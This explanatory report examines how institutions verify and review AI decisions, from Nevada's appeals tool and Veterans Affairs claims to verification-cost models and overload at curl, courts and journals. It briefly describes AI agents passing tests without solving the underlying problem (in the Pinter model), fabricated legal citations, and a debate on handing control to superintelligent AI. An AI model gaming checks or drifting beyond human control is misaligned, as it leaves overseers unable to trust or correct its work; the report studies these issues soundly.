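# Institutional oversight of widely deployed AI judgement: verification, human review and constitutional limits

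## What does overseeing AI judgement involve?

Overseeing AI judgement means checking, correcting and answering for decisions that AI systems make or strongly shape. Institutions have always had to oversee their own staff in similar ways: managers read files, appeal bodies reverse rulings, and courts make employers pay for mistakes. Companies and governments now give many of the same decisions to copies of a few AI models. Oversight arrangements developed for human officials therefore have to cover decision-makers that are much faster and are not people.

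Nevada's unemployment appeals show on a small scale what overseeing AI judgement involves. When the state refuses someone unemployment benefit, that person can appeal to an appeals referee, who hears the case and writes a ruling. Appeals piled up during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in September 2023 the state began working with Google on a tool to clear them. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the AI receives a transcript of the Zoom hearing, compares it with relevant cases and with state and federal law, and recommends a decision. The referee then verifies the findings and the sections of law behind them, and must sign the ruling before it goes out. State officials said that writing a ruling would take five minutes in some cases, down from several hours, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get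 Benefits*.

The recommended decision is an example of AI judgement, meaning an AI output that settles or strongly shapes a decision. A diagnosis or an approved change to a company's software can also be AI judgement. The Nevada referee decides the case but starts from the draft, so the draft counts as AI judgement. An instance is one running copy of an AI model, and thousands of instances of one model can run at once. Verification means finding out whether an output is correct and does what was wanted. The referee does this by checking the draft against the hearing and the statute. Human review means that a person examines a particular output or action and has the power to change it. Human oversight is broader and covers all the arrangements by which people monitor, correct, stop and answer for an AI system. In Nevada it includes the referee, the accuracy target in Google's contract, the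 trials before launch and the courts that hear further appeals.

The contract required a 90 percent success rate, with state workers judging whether each decision was correct, Carson Now reported. A tool that only just met that target would get 100 of every 1,000 appeals wrong, and referees would have to stop those 100 drafts from becoming rulings. At five minutes a ruling, a referee who did nothing else would get through 96 in an eight-hour day. Referees also have to hold hearings, so the real number would be far lower, and someone who has just listened to the claimant is better placed to spot a bad draft. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), a commentary on the website of a Fordham law journal, raises the worry that staff will feel pressure to approve drafts in haste.

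### Checking, correcting and answering

Overseeing AI judgement involves three tasks: checking individual outputs, correcting or stopping the system that produces them, and holding someone legally accountable. An institution can be good at one of these and bad at another.

Nevada's trials show why checking outputs and correcting the system are different jobs. When the agency tested the tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed information in some of the documents, The Nevada Independent reported. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said both faults had since been fixed. The accuracy problems delayed the launch, according to the Associated Press story in Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), which put the total cost at $2.6 million. A referee who struck out the wrong law in one draft would have protected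 only that claimant, because the tool could have repeated the mistake in later drafts, including those sent to other referees, until somebody changed it.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which compensates former soldiers for service-related injuries, appears to be better at checking decisions than at correcting them. Its acting deputy chief information officer, Robert Orifici, told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. Veterans who disagree can ask for a higher-level review. Randy Leger Diaz, a former Marine, did so after the department refused most of his claims. The department admitted errors in collecting his medical evidence, and he eventually received monthly payments for some of the conditions it had rejected.

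The check worked for Leger. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, which reports his story, also gives the department's own totals for evidence-gathering errors, which rose every year from about 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to more than 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. Over the same period, the department expanded Automated Decision Support, a tool that gathers records and summarises medical evidence. The department says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors, and the totals cannot show whether it does, because the number of errors also rises when an office handles more claims. Whatever the cause, reviewers were correcting claims one at a time while the number of faulty claims grew.

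Legal accountability can fail even where the checking looks sound. A Nevada referee signs the ruling, so the judgement is legally the referee's. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* notes that a Nevada district court may not substitute its own judgement for the referee's. This deference makes sense if the referee has weighed the evidence. If a hurried referee has merely accepted an AI draft, the court is deferring to a judgement that no person really made. Claimants may also be unable to object. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, argues that they may not know AI is writing their ruling, cannot opt out, and may never learn why it went wrong.

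It is even harder to identify who is accountable when the AI system is an agent, which takes a series of actions towards a goal with little direction at each step. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that harm may arise from the interaction of a model, the outside tools it uses and the setting where it is deployed, with different companies responsible for each. Each company may hold only part of the evidence about what went wrong. A dispute over who owes compensation might last years, even if a firm switches off the faulty agent within minutes.

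### Before, during or after

People can intervene at different stages of the process. In Nevada, they approve each output before it is used, so a reviewer who spots a mistake can stop it before it harms anyone. But someone has to examine every output carefully, so the work grows with the number of outputs. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* argues that once reviewers can no longer do the work unaided, their approval becomes a formality. Requiring human approval for every output determines when review happens but doesn't ensure that it is effective.

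Monitoring with power to intervene means that a person watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong. It suits agents, whose mistakes often lie in a series of actions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for profit, choosing stock and setting prices. Claude found suppliers for the drinks that staff wanted. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and failed to notice that customers were exploiting it. By the end of the month the business had lost money. A manager approving each sale might have let many of them through, since a single discount is not unusual, but someone watching the accounts would have seen the problem sooner.

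Monitoring also has limits. An automatic shutdown needs a trigger, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that designers can only specify triggers for events they foresee, while an agent may meet others. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and for some actions none exists. Agents may also act too fast for a person to follow, particularly when several work together. Close supervision also reduces the main benefit of using an agent, which is that it can work alone.

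Auditing afterwards means examining outputs, or a sample of them, once they have taken effect. It can reveal patterns that a reviewer could not see in a single file. In April 2026 the inspector general of Veterans Affairs, the department's internal watchdog, reported on 8,000 automated decisions or letters in its pension and fiduciary service that left out findings in the veteran's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. But an audit comes too late to prevent such errors from affecting people, and it helps those people only if the office reopens their cases.

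An institution can combine these. Nevada could have a referee sign every ruling, watch for sudden jumps in the refusal rate, and have a second referee redo a few dozen appeals each month without seeing the drafts. The case for approval beforehand is strongest when mistakes cannot be undone.

### Many instances and many officials

An AI model differs in several ways from a human employee, even a very quick one.

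The obvious differences between AI and human judgement are speed and volume. To double the number of decisions its staff make, an office has to recruit and train more people, but it can double its AI decisions by adding computing power, which doesn't give it any more reviewers.

Instances of the same model can also repeat one another's mistakes more often than officials do. Suppose that each official in an office gets one case in ten wrong, and that a model does too. If the officials' mistakes are independent, the chance that two of them both get a given case wrong is 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a hundred, so a second opinion would catch most mistakes. Two instances of the same model may go wrong on exactly the same cases. At worst, the chance that both are wrong is still one in ten, and a second opinion catches nothing. Errors that different instances or models tend to make on the same cases are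 called correlated errors. They may all affect one group of claimants, such as people who left a job because of illness, who would then lose their claims whichever instance handled the file. In real offices, officials' errors are partly correlated too, because officials who share a training manual share some of its mistakes.

An advantage of a shared fault is that it can be fixed in one place once found, whereas correcting a misreading of the law among fifty referees means persuading fifty people.

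Officials can lose their jobs or professional licences, and in serious cases go to prison, but a model can't be punished in these ways, so liability has to rest on the people and companies around it. Officials can also refuse an order they think is wrong, or tell a journalist about it. Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that governments have always depended on the cooperation of large numbers of soldiers, police and clerks, and that automation could remove the need for it. Developers can train a model to refuse some requests, but every instance then follows the developer's policy, whereas each clerk in an office can follow their own conscience.

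A fair test of an AI system, though, compares it with the office as it actually runs, and human officials do not set a high standard. They are slow: Veterans Affairs had about 600,000 claims pending in July 2026. They get tired, and two of them can rule differently on the same facts. They also make many errors without AI. The 66,000 evidence-gathering errors of fiscal year 2021 came before the department introduced its decision support tool in December 2021. Officials' prejudices are often the source of an AI system's. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that marked down applicants whose résumés mentioned women's activities, and Gardhouse and colleagues explain that this pattern reflected the historical hiring data behind the tool. Conscience is not dependable either, since officials have carried out many unjust orders and the law often shields them from personal liability.

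### Who should have the final decision?

If AI systems came to make better decisions than officials do, it is unclear whether people should keep the final say. The heads of the leading AI companies argued about this in public in November 2026. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The argument is based on an analogy with self-driving cars. On this view, people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, and refusing to let AI decide becomes irrational or even unethical once it is demonstrably better at preventing disasters or curing disease. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive,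 Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

The analogy is strong for cars because everyone agrees on what a crash is. Nevada's 90 percent target measures agreement with state workers, so it could never show that a tool was better than they are. Every disagreement would count as the tool's error. Showing that AI decides benefit appeals better than referees do requires first defining a better decision, using a method that does not simply treat the referees' decisions as correct.

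Rival executives rejected the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* goes further and proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, on the grounds that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

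Amodei responded on the day of the Axios report in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. The post distinguishes governing society from completing a task. Amodei categorically rejected governance by AI. Defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it decides faster and better than democracy, Amodei wrote, but even if that were true, it would not justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. The same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". Amodei wrote that automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a program from start to finish can save many lives, but that some automation may need limits, above all the use of AI to build the next generation of AI without meaningful human supervision. Amodei added that rivals who repeat slogans about human control sell much the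 same products as Anthropic.

Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Axios stood by its story. Amodei's post defended one of the remarks Mills had quoted, about autonomous weapons, but did not address the one about life-critical cases. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, found Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements. thezvi also thought the Axios framing was uncharitable, because AI already makes some decisions whenever a programmer leaves a coding agent to work. thezvi's stronger criticism was that none of the companies has a worked-out alternative to a handover, apart from not building superintelligence.

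Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is clear enough for driving a car, which is a task, and setting a tax rate, which is government, but an unemployment appeal involves both. Software can draft the ruling from start to finish, and through that ruling the state uses its power over one person's income. A single ruling involves perhaps a few thousand dollars. But if one model drafts all of them, its interpretation of what counts as a good reason for leaving a job becomes the state's working policy, though no legislature or court chose it.

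The distinction also presupposes that somebody will decide where the line goes. Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and was giving personal views, describes in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* how control could pass to AI without any such decision. If a company's AI does nearly everything better than its human staff, and people only slow the business down, its managers have a strong incentive to hand over control, and competitors then have to do the same. A benefits office has no competitors, but its backlog creates similar pressure. Under that pressure, Nevada's referees could go on signing every ruling while spending less and less time on each one.

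## Why can checking cost more than producing?

A referee who writes a ruling from scratch has to read the file and work out which law applies, which does much of the checking along the way. When software writes the draft, the referee has to do that work separately to know whether the draft is right. The office therefore saves the most time when the referee checks the least. The risk of checking less depends on the type of task, because some outputs are far easier to check than others.

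### Cheap checks and expensive ones

A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into something a computer can run, rejects many kinds of faulty code within milliseconds. A formal proof is a mathematical argument written out so fully that another program can check every step, usually quickly, even though finding the proof may take years. In both cases checking is fast and needs no expert, and somebody has stated in advance exactly what counts as correct.

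A diagnosis is hard to check. A tumour that a radiologist missed may not become apparent for months. Until then, only another trained reader can judge the scan, and doctors may disagree about whether a faint shadow was worth reporting. A forecast of a new tax's effects takes years to check, and even then nobody can observe what would have happened without the tax.

Long chains of agent actions take a long time to check, even when each step is simple. If an agent takes 50 steps, gets each one right 99 times in 100, and makes its errors independently, the whole chain is right only about 61 percent of the time (0.99^50). A reviewer who spends three minutes on each step needs two and a half hours to check a run that the agent may have finished in ten minutes.

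A quick automatic check can also test the wrong thing if nobody has stated the goal precisely. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a program that passes all its functional tests but has a security hole deep in the software it depends on. The tests took little effort because they covered only what their writers had thought to specify.

Specifying good work also takes experts' time. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark that tests AI models on professional assignments, contains 1,320 tasks. Before anyone graded an AI model's answers, human experts reviewed each task at least three times, and five times on average, to make sure it was realistic and well made.

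Checking also takes increasing effort as it becomes more thorough. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, explain that a reviewer catches the obvious errors on a first look but may have to redo the calculation or consult a specialist to find the rest. Under one formula they use, a reviewer who catches half the errors would catch only two-thirds with twice the effort.

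### The two cost formulas

A paper by Catalini and his co-authors, researchers at MIT, Washington University and UCLA, models the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks. They argue that AI is lowering the cost of producing work much faster than people can expand their capacity to check it, so verification becomes the main limit on economic growth. The model gives each task $i$ a cost to automate and a cost to verify.

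The cost to automate is

$$c_A(i) = \frac{H_i}{K_C\,(A + K_{IP})}$$

Here $H_i$ is the task's "information entropy", a proxy for how many different things someone must measure to do the task well. It is high for business strategy. $K_C$ is the stock of computing power. $A$ is public knowledge, such as published research, and $K_{IP}$ is private knowledge, such as a company's records of unusual cases. Because computing power multiplies knowledge, doubling computing power halves the cost of automating every task.

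The cost to verify is

$$c_H(i) = w \cdot \frac{t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}$$

Here $w$ is the expert's wage and $t_{fb}$ is the feedback latency, the time it takes to learn whether an output was right. $S_{nm}$ is the expert's experience in work that is hard to measure, which grows with practice and fades without it. Experience lowers the cost because a seasoned reviewer can often foresee the outcome. On a scale where a novice has an experience of 1, a reviewer with an experience of 4 who earns 100 dollars an hour can verify an output whose faults surface after two hours for 100 × 2 / 4 = 50 dollars. The formula has no term for computing power.

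Hiring more experienced experts may not make checking cheaper. If pay rises faster than experience, the extra pay outweighs the time saved. Suppose pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, and an expert with twice the experience checks in half the time. That expert earns about 2.8 times as much, so each check costs about 41 percent more. Catalini and colleagues call this possibility a "verification cost disease".

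In the model, a task is worth automating when $c_A$ is below the wage $w$. The firm can afford to verify the task when $c_H$ is below its verification budget $B$, the most it will pay for a check. A rise in wages therefore makes more tasks worth automating and fewer affordable to verify.

Four quantities follow from these conditions:

- $m_A$ is the share of tasks worth automating.
- $m_H$ is the share of tasks affordable to verify.
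- $s_v$, the verifiable share, is the share of tasks that are both.
- $\Delta m = m_A - m_H$ is the measurability gap.

### Ten tasks

In a hypothetical office with ten equal tasks, seven are worth automating, six are affordable to verify, and four are both. The table sorts the tasks into four groups, using the paper's names.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Worth automating | 4 tasks (safe industrial zone) | 3 tasks (runaway risk zone) |
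| Not worth automating | 2 tasks (human artisan zone) | 1 task (pure tacit zone) |

Three tasks in ten, or 0.3, are worth automating but too expensive to check, yet the measurability gap is only 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The gap is smaller because it subtracts the two tasks that people still do and can afford to verify. Being able to check those two does not make the three unchecked ones safer.

If the office found an affordable way to check its one "pure tacit" task, $m_H$ would rise to 0.7 and the gap would fall to zero, but the three risky tasks would be as risky as before.

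Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from $m_A - s_v$, which is 0.3 in this example. They still use the gap as a gauge because it converges with this difference as AI becomes able to do everything. If all ten tasks were worth automating and six were affordable to verify, both would be 0.4. Until then, the gap can understate the risk.

The problem carries over into the rest of the model. The authors score alignment, meaning how closely AI systems keep to what people intend, from 0 to 1 and call it $\tau$. With steady oversight it settles at

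$$\tau^* = \frac{T_{nm}}{T_{nm} + \eta\,\Delta m}$$

where $T_{nm}$ is the time people spend steering and verifying, and $\eta$ is how readily the systems drift. They count a negative gap as zero. In the office with a gap of zero, alignment would therefore climb to a perfect 1 as long as people did any oversight at all, even though three of its seven automatable tasks went unchecked.

### Why firms deploy work they cannot check

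In the model, the office is free to automate its three risky tasks, and doing so saves money immediately. According to Catalini and colleagues, such a firm is betting that its own losses from failures will be smaller than the cost of checking, while other people bear the remaining risk.

Suppose an unchecked output has a 5 percent chance of causing 1,000 dollars of damage, and a 30-dollar check would prevent it. The expected damage is 50 dollars, so the check is worth making. But if customers and bystanders bear 60 percent of the damage, the firm's expected loss is only 20 dollars, so skipping the check saves it 10 dollars on average. Liability rules can reverse this result by making the firm pay for more of the harm.

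Competition adds to the pressure. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article from MIT's business school, Murray writes that companies often ship more AI-written code than anyone can realistically audit, but gives no figure for how often. Catalini compares the hidden risk of doing so to technical debt, the future work created by shortcuts taken in software. According to the working paper, a firm that invests in checking produces tools and lessons that its competitors can also use, so each firm has some reason to wait for others to invest first.

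Employees can face the same incentive inside a firm. Huang and colleagues model a worker who can do a task by hand or pass it to AI, with or without checking the result. In their illustrative numbers, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. The worker gains 8 points from success and loses 6 from failure. The employer gains 14 and loses 12, and bears only 30 percent of the cost of the worker's effort.

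Suppose a task takes a worker 2.5 points of effort, and the worker is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile. The worker ends up with 2 points on average by doing the task by hand and 3.1 by passing it to AI unchecked. The employer gets 6.75 points if the worker does the task and 4.9 if the AI does. The worker therefore has reason to delegate even without laziness or automation bias, and the employer loses as a result.

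Improving the AI helps the employer directly but weakens the case for checking. If the AI's success rate rose from 65 to 95 percent, the same checking effort would find only a seventh as many errors.

Firms can also buy too much checking. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing capacity to looking successful, for instance by passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, writing in a personal capacity. Owners in the model can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, and each decides how much to buy assuming that wages will stay the same. But when all owners verify more, useful production grows and wages rise, so each gains less than expected. If diversion harms nobody outside the firm, the owners end up buying slightly too much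 verification.

The conclusion can change if diversion also makes a loss to the whole economy more likely. Extra verification then has a benefit that no single owner takes into account, which may or may not outweigh the effect on wages. Pinter finds that society gains when firms shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification and this lowers the shared risk. The case that firms check too little therefore depends heavily on how much harm falls on outsiders, and neither paper estimates that harm from real losses. Pinter obtained the figures for the shared risk by asking four AI models for plausible values.

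### Do the assumptions hold?

Catalini and colleagues describe verification as biologically bottlenecked. People do read at a limited speed and take years to become experts, but part of the bottleneck comes from the definition of verification. Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check as execution once somebody turns it into a measurable test, such as an automatic test of a piece of code. Verification is therefore, by definition, the checking that still needs people, however much machines have taken over.

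The verification budget is also set by what a firm is willing to pay, not by human biology. Even with the same reviewer, a firm that will pay up to 60 dollars for a check will buy one that costs 50, while a firm that will pay only 40 won't.

The treatment of delay is also questionable. If the fault in the earlier example took a year to surface instead of two hours, the formula would put the cost of verifying it at 219,000 dollars, as though the reviewer worked day and night for the whole year. The justification given is that somebody remains responsible for the outcome until the truth is known. Carrying that risk has a real cost, but a firm can cover it with money without using up a year of an expert's attention.

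The model's assumption that only verified AI work adds to the economy's productive capacity is harder to defend. A correct translation is useful to its reader whether or not anyone has checked it, and in Huang and colleagues' example the unchecked AI succeeds 65 percent of the time. Checking can also be partial. A firm that can't afford a full review may be able to afford a quick one that catches half the errors.

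The assumption also creates a gap in the model's own accounts. The authors calculate the harmful "leak" from unchecked work as

$$X_A = (1 - \tau)(1 - s_v)\,L_a$$

where $L_a$ is the amount of AI work deployed and $s_v$ now means the verified share of that work, rather than of all tasks. Suppose the office deploys 70 units of AI work, ten on each of its seven automatable tasks, with alignment at 0.9. Thirty units go unchecked, and the leak is a tenth of those, or 3 units. The other 27 are unchecked but do what people wanted. They add nothing to production and are not part of the leak, so they simply disappear.

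A more modest claim would be that unchecked work is worth less when mistakes are expensive and buyers cannot tell good output from bad. That would still explain why firms deploy too much unchecked work in some settings, but it gives much weaker support to the warning of a "hollow economy", in which measured output soars while people benefit little from it.

The paper also does not calibrate its model. It takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, does not estimate the entropy or feedback latency of any task, and uses graphs only as illustrations. Some evidence suggests that production is getting cheaper. Murray cites the authors' figure that AI accuracy on SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, rose from 4.4 to 71.7 percent in a year. But the paper does not measure the cost of checking. Its prediction that AI will eventually be able to do every task cheaply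 follows from the formula for $c_A$, which falls towards zero as computing power grows. The model therefore shows how a gap could widen, but not how wide the gap is now or how fast it is changing.

Software may also be a poor guide to other fields. In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini calls software "special" because it has the fastest feedback and the most automated tests, but he expects the same forces to affect legal due diligence and medical triage.

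### Making checks cheaper

The most direct reply to the model is that technology can lower the cost of checking as well as producing. Catalini and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend monitoring tools that condense an agent's long record of actions into a few warnings for an expert to investigate, and tamper-evident logs of which model did what with which data. In their formula, halving the feedback latency cuts the cost of the 50-dollar check to 25 dollars. The paper describes a biological bottleneck, but Catalini was much more hopeful when he spoke to Farsight. He said that such tools, together with rules that make firms pay for the risks they create, could turn verification from "an infinite, biological" problem into "a finite, economic, and technological one".

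Formal methods could reduce the effort of checking much further for some tasks. People write down exactly what a program must do, the producer supplies a proof that it does so, and a proof checker verifies the proof. If the program runs to 10,000 lines and the requirement to 50, the human reviewer can concentrate on the 50. As the working paper points out, people can use a result safely without understanding how the AI reached it, provided they can verify it. For work of this kind, computing power can reduce the effort of checking as well as producing.

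The remaining difficulty is writing the requirement. A proof can show that a program follows a rule, but someone still has to judge whether it is the right rule. Nevada could state precisely that no payment may exceed the legal maximum, and a program could check every ruling against that limit. It is much harder to write down what counts as a good reason to leave a job, and the referee still has to go back to the hearing to check that part of a draft.

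## Where has AI output outrun human review?

The time each check takes matters more as the number of checks grows. Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances of a model, and each makes 20 consequential decisions a day, for a total of 20,000 a day. At five minutes each, checking them all takes about 1,667 hours. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful checking a day, the company needs about 278 reviewers. If it has only 30, they can spend about 32 seconds on each decision, or they can spend five minutes each on about 11 percent of the decisions and leave the rest unchecked.

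Review workloads depend on how much each person delegates. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user instruction led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which takes ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it, so reviewers have to examine many choices that no person made.

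The count of bad AI output can rise even when review is working, because people are submitting more work, the work is getting worse, or reviewers are spotting and recording more of its faults. The cause differs between open-source software, the courts and scientific publishing.

### Security reports to curl

The open-source program curl transfers data over the internet and has billions of installations. Its maintainers, who review and approve changes to the project, also handle reports from outsiders who think they have found a security flaw. Until early 2026, the project paid a bounty for reports that identified a real flaw.

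In 2025, the curl project received many AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. The share of reports that identified a real vulnerability fell from roughly one in six to one in twenty or thirty, according to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026). In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none identified a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, ended its bug bounty to remove the incentive for careless reports.

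By spring the reports had become much better. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes reports arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, with 15 to 16 percent confirmed as vulnerabilities. Twice as many reports at three times the success rate would mean about six times as many real vulnerabilities to handle. In May, the blogger Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026 describes a stretch of about ten a day.

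Better reports also take longer to check. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that does not exist, but a plausible one needs investigation. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) put the work at hours to days per issue. At four hours each, ten reports a day would need 40 hours of checking, or nearly seven people working six-hour days.

In November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had joined sent a single email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. The share confirmed as vulnerabilities was low partly because curl had recently raised its bar for calling something a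 vulnerability. In total, 41 of the 45 findings pointed to real problems, and eleven were still waiting for a fix about two weeks later.

At curl, the volume of reports rose throughout, while their quality fell and then recovered. The maintainers struggled first with reports they had to reject and then with reports they had to act on. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that Stenberg mainly credits better AI tools for the recovery. Ending curl's bounty may have helped too, but it would not explain why maintainers of other projects, including glibc and Node.js, described the same change.

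### Code contributions

Outsiders also offer open-source projects new code through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a maintainer either merges or rejects. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 widely used projects and used activity in 2023 and 2024 to forecast 2025, assuming earlier patterns continued. Pull requests were 6.8 percent above the forecast, or about 520 extra a week.

The increase averaged fewer than two pull requests per project each week, but it varied widely between projects. At Kibana, a data-visualisation tool, the weekly average rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025. Regular contributors supplied about 95 percent of the extra pull requests across the sample, so newcomers using chatbots were not the main source.

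The evidence on quality is less clear. The share of pull requests merged was only about 1 percent below the forecast overall, but 18 percent below it for one-time contributors. Those contributors may have sent worse code, and overloaded maintainers may have become quicker to reject work from strangers. Afroz and colleagues had no comparison group of projects untouched by AI, so other changes in 2025 could account for some of the difference.

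In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked with terms such as "slop" or "AI spam". They found 1,786 opened between July 2024 and July 2026. The monthly number rose from a handful in early 2025 to a peak of 342 in May 2026.

The rise partly reflects maintainers' growing use of the phrase "AI slop", which became popular during the same period. The count omits bad pull requests that maintainers closed without using the phrase. It is therefore a minimum for the amount of slop they received, and it cannot show how fast the true amount grew. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any marked cases, and two projects supplied 42 percent of the total. Maintainers gave no reason for 439 of the closures or labels, which Raskin and colleagues suggest may be a sign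 of fatigue.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed documents citing cases that an AI model made up, often called hallucinations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with these hallucinations. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 12 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill.

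Charlotin's database cannot show what share of filings contain invented citations. It counts decisions in which a court dealt with the problem, along with some where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed, and is not meant to track every fake citation. The total therefore grows when more people file invented citations and when more judges look for them and write about what they find. Publicity can also increase the total, because contributors send in cases.

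A separate Canadian count rose from 8 decisions in 2024 to 104 in 2025 and 146 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). About 83 percent of the Canadian decisions involved people without a lawyer. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, said that these people's filings were now better written but contained more fictitious references, which courts have to check one by one.

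Unlike security reports, citations are easy to check, and the problem in court filings with faulty citations is that the filer did not check them. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants for two years. According to the court's press release, *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026), a cursory search of its case-law database would have exposed many of her errors.

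Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark lawsuit in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer had run the brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself, and he kept filing false citations after the court warned him. The judge entered judgment against his client and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs.

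Most penalties are much lighter. In Canada, 77 percent of the cases examined ended with a warning or no recorded sanction. Courts have also tried to make filers check their citations in advance. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes a court rule change that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Recorded cases have kept rising, but nobody knows how many filings use AI, so we can't tell whether the penalties have made individual filers more careful.

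Courts have failed to check their own AI output too. A federal judge in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order that cited a nonexistent appeal decision and declarations by fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool on the draft. In October 2026 an appeals court vacated a later injunction and sent the case to another judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

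### Conferences and journals

Scientific publishing relies on peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received more than 23,000 submissions. If each paper needed three reviews of four hours, reviewing them all would take more than 276,000 hours. AI systems produced reviews for the conference within a day.

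That workload does not show that AI caused it. The submission total includes papers that people wrote unaided, and a growing research field would bring in more papers anyway. Xu and colleagues also cite the journal *Organization Science*, which describes rising submissions and unsustainable reviewer workloads, but they give no figure for the share of papers that AI wrote. The evidence that AI output has outrun review is much weaker here than for curl.

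There is some evidence that AI has changed the reviews themselves. In studies that Xu and colleagues summarise, Baumann and others found that AI reviewers' assessments were more alike than people's, and that authors could manipulate AI scores by using AI to reword their papers superficially. Latona and others found that reviewers who used AI tended to give higher scores, which could tip borderline papers into acceptance. A conference could therefore finish its reviews on time but accept worse papers.

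### Where the checking goes

Someone who files a brief without checking its citations passes that work to others. Suppose AI saves a lawyer three hours on a brief with 60 citations, and the lawyer checks none of them. If the opposing lawyer and a court clerk each spend two minutes on every citation, they spend four hours between them. The lawyer's office records a saving, but the total work has increased by an hour.

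Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when people stop supervising an agent's individual steps, verification shifts to setting its permissions beforehand and repairing its mistakes afterwards. A company that lets an agent book travel no longer has to approve each click, but staff still have to decide which accounts the agent may use, how much it may spend and which actions need approval. They also have to correct any wrong bookings.

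This can be a good trade-off, since one well-chosen spending limit may replace thousands of approvals. It works badly when people who never agreed to the arrangement have to fix the agent's mistakes. If the agent cancels another passenger's trip, that passenger has to discover what happened and find someone who can correct it.

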